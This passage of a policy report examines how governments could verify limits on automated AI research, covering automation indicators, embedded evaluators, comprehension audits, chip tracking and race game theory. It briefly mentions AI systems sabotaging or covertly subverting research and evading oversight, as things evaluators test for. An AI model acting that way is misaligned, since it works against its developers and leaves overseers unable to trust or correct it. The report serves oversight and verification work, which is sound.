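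The power to demand documents would not be enough by itself. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would let the federal government ask developers for code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and Kwon and Casper point out that they get no signal from a model that never leaves its developer.

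None of these laws gives other countries a way to see whether a limit has been broken. California may pass developers' reports to its own agencies and legislature and to the federal government, and New York may pass them to other government bodies. Kwon and Casper describe no duty to inform a foreign government. Australia would probably learn of an American handoff only if the company, an employee or a journalist chose to reveal it.

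### Signs that automation is advancing

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that companies and governments could track. It recommends using several together because none is reliable on its own.

| Indicator | Change to watch for |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Scores rise faster on capabilities research than on safety research |
| Scores of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | AI alone does best |
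| Drills in which an AI is told to sabotage research | Oversight catches less of the sabotage |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Models misbehave more |
| Computation needed for a fixed level of performance | It falls faster, for a sustained period |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Capabilities teams gain more than safety teams |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a training run | It grows |
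| How researchers spend their time | They spend less of it on oversight |
| Defects in work that AI produced | More of them get past review |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | They become more frequent or more serious |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | The number falls or the spread widens |
| How the company divides its computing power | More goes to running models internally |
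| Computing's share of research spending | It rises |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | The list gets longer |

AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the list of actions that need no approval are probably the best indicators of a handoff. If a developer kept honest records, letting its AI clear new models for use would change at least one of these indicators. Most other indicators are ambiguous. For example, a company that spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a computing share of 90%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a bigger model, the share rises to about 95%, even if AI does no more of the research.

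Outsiders can estimate from public sources how many researchers a company has and how it divides its computing power. They need the company's cooperation to learn nearly everything else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets, but another country could not tell which company had crossed a line.

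Some developers already publish part of this. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) find in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on output and automation. Anthropic also reports on its ability to oversee and interrupt its agents, and OpenAI on the pace of its experiments. Neither company measures whether its staff understand what the agents produce, and neither has said what level of any indicator would make it slow down. Sarma and colleagues also found no systematic reporting by frontier developers on how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

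### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing access to a developer's work. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to act on those promises, on terms the companies negotiated themselves.

Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, which it would pay directly. The two companies were already business partners, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

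Anthropic's later arrangement with METR is more convincing. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public, but may not disclose the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need its approval to publish.

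The evaluator's right to question redactions has some value because readers learn when the company has removed evidence the evaluator thought they should see. But readers still can't judge that evidence, which was the problem with METR's heavily redacted review of Anthropic in November.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

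- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but it can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters because the best evidence of a handoff might be an engineer's admission that nobody checked the AI's verdict. If OpenAI declined to confirm the admission and Apollo could not establish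 it independently, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get access chosen for each task instead of the access an employee has. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise.

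Employees may also hesitate to talk to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people can't read everything, but they could still do a good job on a narrow question, such as who checked the safety assessment of the latest model, if the company lets them choose the question.

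### Testing whether people understand the work

Evaluators could also question the people who approve the AI's work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which staff must explain a piece of research to independent auditors without help from AI. The audits are meant to expose approvals given without anyone understanding the work.

The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, documents and experiment records. They would pick a piece of work, such as a change to the training method, and study it before telling the team. They would then call the team to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice to cram. For each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process, at least one team member would have to be able to explain it. The team would also need to be familiar with the results and the analysis behind them.

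A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes some gaps, or fail. If it fails, the company would have to stop releasing or internally using any system that depends on the work until the team had corrected its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. The team could appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The restrictions would stay in place during the appeal, and the board would rely mainly on the original meeting so that appealing didn't give the team extra time to study.

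Auditors need to sample only a small part of the work to discover that a company has widely lost track of what its AI is doing. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. A random sample could easily miss a single handoff, so auditors would also have to select the most consequential decisions for review.

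Some evidence suggests that human review is already stretched. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output grew by 183%. For code with signs of AI use, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for all code. Reviewers would show about the same drop if they wrote as many comments as before on almost three times as much code, though the two figures cover somewhat different groups. Frontier companies may work differently, but the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written of his own work, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

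The main weakness of these audits for a handoff is that Bodkin and colleagues deliberately do not expect staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. An audit would catch staff who did not know how their AI had reached its verdict on a successor. But a team that could clearly explain how the AI tested the successor could pass even if the tests measured the wrong thing. No company has tried the method yet. The proposal also leaves a company's research managers responsible for enforcing the results.

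### What rival states could check

Companies let evaluators in voluntarily, and a government might conceal a breach by its own developers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine what the United States and China could verify about each other if either might use all the resources of a state to cheat.

Inspectors would start by finding the chips. They can visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They can then compare the count with factory records. If a country received 100,000 chips and they find only 97,000, the country has to account for the other 3,000. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because many small sites can now work together as one big one.

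Future chips could also report their location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, which a government might extract and use to fake the location.

The next step is to check what the chips are doing. An operator could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the record. They would then add up the hours. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 would be enough for about 7 × 10²³ FLOP on Nvidia's H100s. That is below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run, but about 70 times the level at which it would require advance approval.

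Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The slow link can carry text to users but is too slow for the large volume of updates chips exchange when training a large model together.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves hidden | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | How many declared chips there are, and whether any leave | What the chips are doing | Yes |
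| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | What the chip is doing | No, chips need better security |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups are not training a large model together | What people use the running models for | Nearly, with small changes to existing technology |
| Rerunning a sample of jobs | That the sampled records are true | Jobs missing from the records | No, both sides need a data centre they trust |
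| A tamper-proof processor beside each chip | That the chip is running the declared job | Why someone ordered the job | No, though one version might take less than two years to develop |
| Model tests in a secure part of the chip | That inspectors tested the model actually in use | Whether the test measures safety | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything that staff know, including who checked a safety verdict | What staff do not know or will not tell | Yes |

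The estimates in the last column date from November 2024. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they covered needed years of development, and Fist and colleagues were still urging the United States to speed up such work in August 2026. Physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so Scher and Thiergart believe governments could verify many agreements fairly soon, assuming strong political support. However, a government worried about spies might find it harder to accept a foreign inspector in its best data centre than a new kind of chip.

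Interviews and whistleblowing are the only methods in the table that could directly expose a handoff. They are cheap and have a long record in other fields, but they depend on people who know what happened and feel safe enough to talk. Fewer people will know what happened as agents take over more of the research.

### A data centre that runs research agents

Suppose two rival governments agree that AI agents may not do AI research without close human direction. One declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s and says the chips run a chatbot for the public, but a third of them run agents that look for better ways to train AI.

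The inspectors count 10,000 chips, as declared. They also require slow links between groups of 128. These don't hinder the agents, because an agent that writes and tests code runs a finished model, much as a chatbot does. The agents can also run their experiments inside one group. At full speed, 128 H100s perform 10²² FLOP in less than a day, so these experiments don't have to be tiny.

Automated research would leave some clues in how a data center is used. Research agents work around the clock and send most of their output to other machines nearby, whereas a chatbot's answers go to customers outside the building, who mostly ask for them during waking hours. The agents also start many small training runs, which serving a chatbot doesn't require. Inspectors who could tell training from ordinary use would have good reason to ask about these runs.

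But a state could disguise most of this by generating fake customer traffic, sending the agents' requests through ordinary customer accounts, or moving the experiments to an undeclared site. Some genuine customers also leave coding agents running all night or train small models of their own. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would find it difficult to identify a chip's activity from outward signs, such as its power consumption, if a state were trying to deceive them. Temporary access to the code would make this easier.

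Outsiders could usually tell whether a limit had been broken by reading the agents' instructions and output. But those records also contain customers' private conversations and the company's trade secrets, so the host government would probably refuse access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trust could one day read the records and report only whether it found a violation. The two governments would then rely on an AI's judgment that they could not fully check, much as a developer does in a handoff.

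Another option is to train the models to refuse research that breaks the agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but they compare doing the same for much more capable systems to solving alignment.

Even with full access to the agents' records, inspectors might not be able to tell whether the official who signed a safety report had understood it. They would have to question the official to find out.

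### Research that needs fewer chips

Most of these methods depend on watching chips, so they become less useful as AI research needs fewer chips. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart count better algorithms among the main obstacles to verification.

Supporters of verification can reply that the agents need chips too, and that an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Anyone breaking the limit might therefore have to run large experiments that inspectors could detect. Chan, Winter and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether large experiments are needed. Small experiments may reveal little about frontier models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small ones and may get better at it.

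A hidden workforce of AI agents would need few chips by a frontier developer's standards. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate how large a workforce one developer could run once AI does expert-level research. On their estimate, a state that hid computing power equal to just 1% of that developer's could have the equivalent of at least 10,000 top researchers, though little computing power would be left for experiments.

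The urgency of an agreement also depends on whether AI research needs large experiments. If it does, a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion, and inspectors would have a good chance of catching anyone who tried to start one secretly. If small experiments are enough, progress could be much faster, and a cheater might need only a few hidden racks of chips. Counting chips is therefore likely to work best when the danger is growing slowly.

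## Whether first-mover incentives would defeat an agreement

Even a government or company that expected to be caught might break an agreement if starting first gave it a large enough advantage. At the FAR.AI event in October 2026, some people described recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Others disagreed, and Conitzer built a simple game to see when the description fits.

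### A game with two players

Two developers, or two countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1 but does expected damage *d* to both players, even if the other holds back.

If the damage from two processes adds up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *d*, whatever its rival does, so it starts if *d* is below 1. When both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*d*. That is worse than the 0 they would get by both holding back if *d* is above one half. Between one half and 1, the game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma. These are the payoffs for *d* = 3/4, with A's first:

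| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A holds back** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Each side does better by starting, whatever the other does, so both start and both lose. If *d* were below 1/2, both would start and be better off. If *d* were above 1, neither would want to start, even without an agreement.

The game changes if one process is as dangerous as two. Perhaps recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Once a rival has started, a player that joins in then adds no further danger. These are the payoffs for *d* = 3/2:

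| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A holds back** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A wants to hold back too. But if B starts, A would rather start and lose 1/2 than hold back and lose 3/2. This makes the game a Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium where both players hold back and another where both start. In either equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing course alone.

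Conitzer compares the situation to two neighbours in a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable material. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one neighbour's candles are going to burn the house down anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. He thinks people could get into this situation out of habit, because they had always lit tiny candles safely and kept lighting candles when the shops had only big ones.

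Conitzer expects the truth to lie somewhere between these two assumptions about damage. The middle row of this table extends his game to a case where a second process adds half as much damage as the first:

| Damage added by a second process | Both start and both gain | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Neither wants to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | *d* below 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | Never | Above 1 |
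| Half as much | *d* below 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Above 2 |
| None | *d* below 1 | Never | Above 1 | Never |

### Enforcement or assurance

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement needs enforcement because each player gains by cheating on a partner that keeps its word. At *d* = 3/4, that gain is 1/4, so the agreement has to reduce a cheater's payoff by more than 1/4.

In a Stag Hunt, neither player wants to cheat if the other holds back, but each needs to be confident that the other will hold back. A player should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above 1/*d*, which is 67% when *d* is 3/2 and 10% when *d* is 10. The players therefore need less trust in each other when both think self-improvement is more dangerous.

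Both tables count only the players' gains and losses. In the invented figures used earlier, a developer gained 10 units from a handoff and its own expected loss was 0.2, which makes *d* 0.02. Two such developers would go ahead and want no agreement, though the world would lose. If a government's country stood to gain 50 units and would bear a fifth of the 10,000-unit loss, a 2% chance of failure would give it an expected loss of 40 units, and *d* would be 0.8. If damage adds up, two such governments would have good reason to want a treaty that their own companies did not want.

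The game also leaves out differences of opinion. Suppose one process is as dangerous as two, and A thinks *d* is 1/2 while B thinks it is 3. A will start regardless of what B does. B would hold back if A did, but it knows that A won't, so it starts too. Only a penalty or better evidence about the danger would change A's decision; assurances from B would not.

Assurance is harder with more players. At *d* = 3/2, a player with one rival needs to be 67% sure that the rival will hold back before it will hold back too. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is only 66%, so the player would start.

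### More teams and more information

Conitzer's players are evenly matched, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams of unequal ability. Each team chooses a level of safety precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus that level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

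The result depends partly on enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The next table applies their formulas to a race in which abilities range from 0 to 2, so talent can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any team's ability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
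|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These figures describe a hypothetical race, but the pattern is informative. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and sharing technology. A multinational project would be one way to merge teams. But when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that cuts corners is less likely to win.

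In this model, letting teams know each other's progress increases the danger because they can tell when skipping precautions would benefit them. A leader that sees the runner-up close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. This result may not count against making developers report their progress, because the teams in the model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other afterwards.

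### When rivals can respond

Information can help when players can react to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Each advance brings profit and some risk of a disaster that would end both firms. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other does.

If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, neither races forever. A delay puts the firm that stops first at a greater disadvantage, because it falls behind and remains exposed to the risks its rival creates until the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

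Trust matters too, because a firm may fear that its rival will keep racing no matter what. Fudenberg and Koh find that with little trust, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race forever. With high trust, endless racing becomes unlikely.

Getting news sooner that a rival has stopped racing doesn't always help firms stop. It lets a firm stop sooner after its rival does, which rewards the rival for going first. But a firm also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait for the other, neither stops. In one example, where a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop, the two can still agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive. If news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race. If it is faster still,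 stopping first becomes worthwhile. Such low trust is enough only because racing in this example is expected to lead to disaster after about one period.

In *Import AI 468*, Clark draws the lesson "trust, but verify". He thinks any slowdown would require companies to share information about their AI development and tools to verify it, much as nuclear arms control did. This is right but incomplete, because the paper also gives a reason to agree on a stopping date, so that nobody waits for anyone else to stop first.

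In practice, companies can slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this, with safety research advancing at a steady rate. In this model, disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means advancing AI only as fast as safety research advances.

The possible outcomes depend on how dangerous it is for AI to be ahead of safety. In one example, safety advances at half the top speed of AI, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as a rival's progress lowers them. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5, firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both equilibria, much as in a Stag Hunt. Above 1, pacing remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not, because a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival raced on.

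Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the danger stays constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and safety advances at three quarters of AI's top speed instead of half, those boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. Alignment research therefore both reduces the danger and makes it easier for rivals to cooperate. But if automated alignment research speeds up AI itself just as much, the second benefit disappears.

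A lead doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation either. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down, lets its rival catch up and then continues at the same pace. In one example, slowing down for a rival that never reciprocates costs the leader only about 1.5% of its expected profits. However, a leader that is already too far ahead of safety may prefer to keep racing.

Companies usually keep their newest models private for a while. This delay makes cheating more attractive because a firm can build up a lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short, but they can sustain it with any delay if the danger is high enough.

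Armstrong and colleagues warn that a race can become more dangerous when rivals know more about each other's progress. An inspector could reduce this risk by telling each side whether the other was keeping to the agreed limit without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough. Rivals would then know whether to respond but have less reason to panic about a narrow lead.

All these models simplify a great deal. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit and know how dangerous their technology is. Real executives may care about people outside the company, which would make restraint easier, but they may also underestimate the danger, which would make it harder.

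### How large the advantage would be

The benefit of going first depends largely on how much automation would speed up AI research, and therefore on whether the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The 90% intervals for the three areas of research are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so *r* could well be below 1 in two of them.

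Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and assume that nothing else holds research back. Under those assumptions, the quality of AI software would take 4.5 months to double at first, and each further doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings would take about 17 months.

This would greatly enlarge a small lead. If two developers follow this path 4.5 months apart, the leader's software starts out twice as good as its rival's. After 17 months the rival is still 4.5 months behind, but the leader's software is about 30 times as good. If *r* were exactly 1, it would still be only twice as good.

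The progress a leader loses by pausing grows in the same way. A month's pause would lose it less than a quarter of a doubling at the beginning, but more than three doublings after the first nine. An agreement would therefore be much easier to reach before an intelligence explosion than during one.

Several things could slow the explosion or prevent it:

- **Computing power:** developers might run short of chips for experiments.
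- **Data:** the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even today's pace past 2028. AI can learn from its own attempts in mathematics and coding, but progress in subjects such as biology may depend on slow experiments in the real world.
- **Tasks that resist automation:** people might have to keep doing some of the research, and nobody has good data on how much.
- **Time:** a big training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are.

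The estimates of *r* could also be too high or too low. They come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. But most of them leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run. Ho and Whitfill also measured the research workforce by counting people who had published papers, which is a crude measure of what happens inside secretive companies.

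AI research does not seem to have reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration, where AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) as finding that productivity gains from automation are still below the threshold for this. They add that newer systems are probably approaching it.

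The point at which AI progress becomes self-amplifying might be hard to see. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, points out that research can speed up for other reasons, such as bigger budgets, and that self-amplifying progress can look ordinary at first. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before is therefore weak evidence either way. Burtsev would look instead at whether each improvement in AI's research ability produces a larger one in the next generation.

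He also shows that rivals can cross the threshold together when neither would alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at a laboratory leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and, because ideas spread, 0.4 units at its rival. Neither laboratory's own feedback would sustain itself, but each unit leads to 1.1 more across the two. The explosion would still happen, though the first mover's lead would be smaller because its rival shares the gains. An agreement designed to detect only a single runaway laboratory could miss this kind of explosion.

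A larger speed-up makes an agreement harder to keep because it increases the benefit of starting. Conitzer sets that benefit at 1, so doubling it while the damage stays the same halves *d*, for example from 3/2 to 3/4. With that change, players who had no wish to start would want to cheat if damage adds up, and players who needed only reassurance would both go ahead if a second process adds no damage. A faster explosion would probably also be more dangerous, which would raise *d* again, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. A faster explosion would certainly leave less time for outside review, whereas a small speed-up would weaken both the temptation and the time pressure.

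### What companies have done under competition

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said "I think so", and Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh cite this exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. But players in a Prisoner's Dilemma also prefer joint restraint, and they still cheat. A better test would be whether either man would pause if he were certain his rivals had stopped.

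The following month, Anthropic weakened its pledge to halt development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is good evidence that competition can weaken a company's promise to pause on its own, even when the company emphasizes caution. It doesn't show that Anthropic would break a mutual agreement, because no rival had made a promise in return.

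Under the new condition, developers pause only when they are clearly ahead, so if two are close, neither pauses. Armstrong and colleagues also expect the leader to take the fewest precautions when the race is close.

The pauses later in the year were more encouraging, but OpenAI's is weak evidence that it would give up an advantage for the sake of others. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and a company that cannot contain its own agents has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem.

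OpenAI's pause in September is better evidence, because the company reported that it caused a real competitive disadvantage and had no assurance that its rivals would slow down. Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, even though it had loosened its own commitment in February. These decisions suggest that companies will sometimes slow down without waiting for their rivals to do so first. They may also have made it easier for the two companies to trust each other, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI's pause led to Anthropic's delay.

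But both companies were free to resume at any time. At the starting pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, pausing for six weeks means losing about a third of a doubling. Nobody has yet had to give up an advantage that looked decisive, and no government has faced the choice at all.

### What could change the incentives

**Penalties** address the Prisoner's Dilemma directly, but they must be larger when cheating may go undetected. At *d* = 3/4, deterring a player certain to be caught takes a penalty of more than 1/4. If inspectors would catch only one breach in five, the penalty must exceed 5/4, which is more than the whole benefit of self-improvement. Handoffs are so hard to detect that penalties alone would probably not deter them. A country that gained a decisive lead might also be too powerful to punish.

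Smaller penalties are more useful in a Stag Hunt. At *d* = 3/2, with an expected penalty of 1/4, a player needs to be only 50% confident that the other will cooperate, down from 67%.

**Sharing the benefits** reduces the gain from cheating. When *d* = 3/4, neither player would want to start self-improvement if each had to give its rival more than a quarter of whatever it gained. Medical discoveries are easy to share in this way, but military superiority isn't, because a country that shares it no longer has it. The winner may also have little reason to keep a promise to share once it has won. Members could instead get something valuable, such as access to chips, for as long as they comply.

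**Reciprocal steps** turn one big decision into many small ones. If players face the choice at *d* = 3/4 repeatedly, one that cheats gains 1/4 once and then loses 1/2 in every later round, because its rival stops cooperating. Cheating leaves a player worse off overall as long as it values each round at more than a third of the one before. The threat of losing cooperation fails to deter cheating if a single breach could bring permanent dominance, because later rounds wouldn't matter. Rivals should therefore begin with steps on which they could survive being cheated, such as pausing one kind of training for a month.

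**Conditional commitments** are most useful when rivals would rather hold back together but fear being the only one to do so. "We will stop if you stop" leaves each side waiting for the other. A better version specifies the date, the work that will stop and the evidence that will show it has stopped, and takes effect only once every developer that matters has signed. A company then risks almost nothing by signing early, because it doesn't have to stop before its rivals do. The September statements by Amodei and Altman would be much more useful in this form. But a commitment between companies would need some protection from competition law, and it would be hard to sustain if a rival abroad stayed out.

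## What earlier reviews of experiments with worldwide risk show

If an agreement lets developers go ahead once they have shown that doing so is safe, somebody has to judge whether they have shown it. Physicists have faced similar questions since the 1940s, when some first worried that an experiment might destroy life on Earth. The bomb project and the two particle colliders described here each relied largely on reviewers chosen by the organisation that wanted to proceed. The reviewers found no real danger, and the work went ahead. Biologists recently concluded that something nobody has yet built would pose a real danger.

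### Brookhaven's heavy-ion collider

Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. The collisions briefly recreate the hot matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. In 1999 readers of *Scientific American* asked whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but mentioned another possibility, a "strangelet". The law professor Eric Johnson tells the story in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

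Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains a third kind, strange quarks. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it consumed the planet. Wilczek did not find this plausible, but his letter led to a surge of questions from the press.

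Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists to investigate: Wilczek himself, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss. Jaffe told a student newspaper that the director had to take an "absurd" question seriously because ignoring it would have hurt the laboratory's reputation. The panel finished in September 1999 and saw no reason to delay.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (revised May 2000), lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last for a while, their stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to produce one. Theory suggested that each condition was unlikely to be met.

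The panel could recommend a delay, but only the laboratory or the US government could order one. Members of the public had prompted the review, but neither they nor other countries had a formal part in it.

### How cosmic rays test a collider

Nobody can try a collider on a few spare planets first, so the reviewers looked for places where nature had already run the experiment. Their argument goes like this:

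1. Cosmic rays are particles that cross space at close to the speed of light. Some are heavy nuclei such as iron.
2. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it. Fast iron nuclei hit iron in its surface about 60 billion times a second, which adds up to roughly 10²⁸ collisions in five billion years.
3. If such collisions could easily make a dangerous strangelet, one would probably have turned the Moon into strange matter by now.
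4. The Moon is still there, so the chance of disaster per collision must be very small.

The last step is to infer that if *N* natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance that *n* similar artificial collisions will cause one is unlikely to be much above *n*/*N*.

Jaffe and colleagues applied this to another fear, that a collision could shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have happened close enough, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached Earth. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the upper bound on the risk is 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

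The bound for strangelets is much weaker. Many of the collisions counted in step 2 are less energetic than RHIC's, and the speed of their products might also matter. Nuclei in a collider meet head-on, so what they produce can end up almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, the products fly on at high speed and might break up before they could do any harm. The panel had to make assumptions about these speeds.

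A team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, avoided this problem by considering collisions between cosmic rays in space. Some of those collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. But the limit does not cover strangelets that decay within a second, because they would vanish before reaching a star. One made on Earth might still last long enough to start a catastrophe.

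Each team had found a flaw in the other's argument. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that neither bound would hold under sufficiently unlikely assumptions, and they based their case on theory.

### What Calogero and Kent objected to

Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who had led the Pugwash disarmament conferences, thought the chance of disaster was tiny. He still published detailed objections in 2000 and complained that the physicists seemed "more concerned with the public relations impact" than with complete objectivity.

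In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, found several ways the cosmic-ray bounds could fail, though none weakened the theoretical case. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he asked how small a risk of destroying the world has to be before anyone should accept it.

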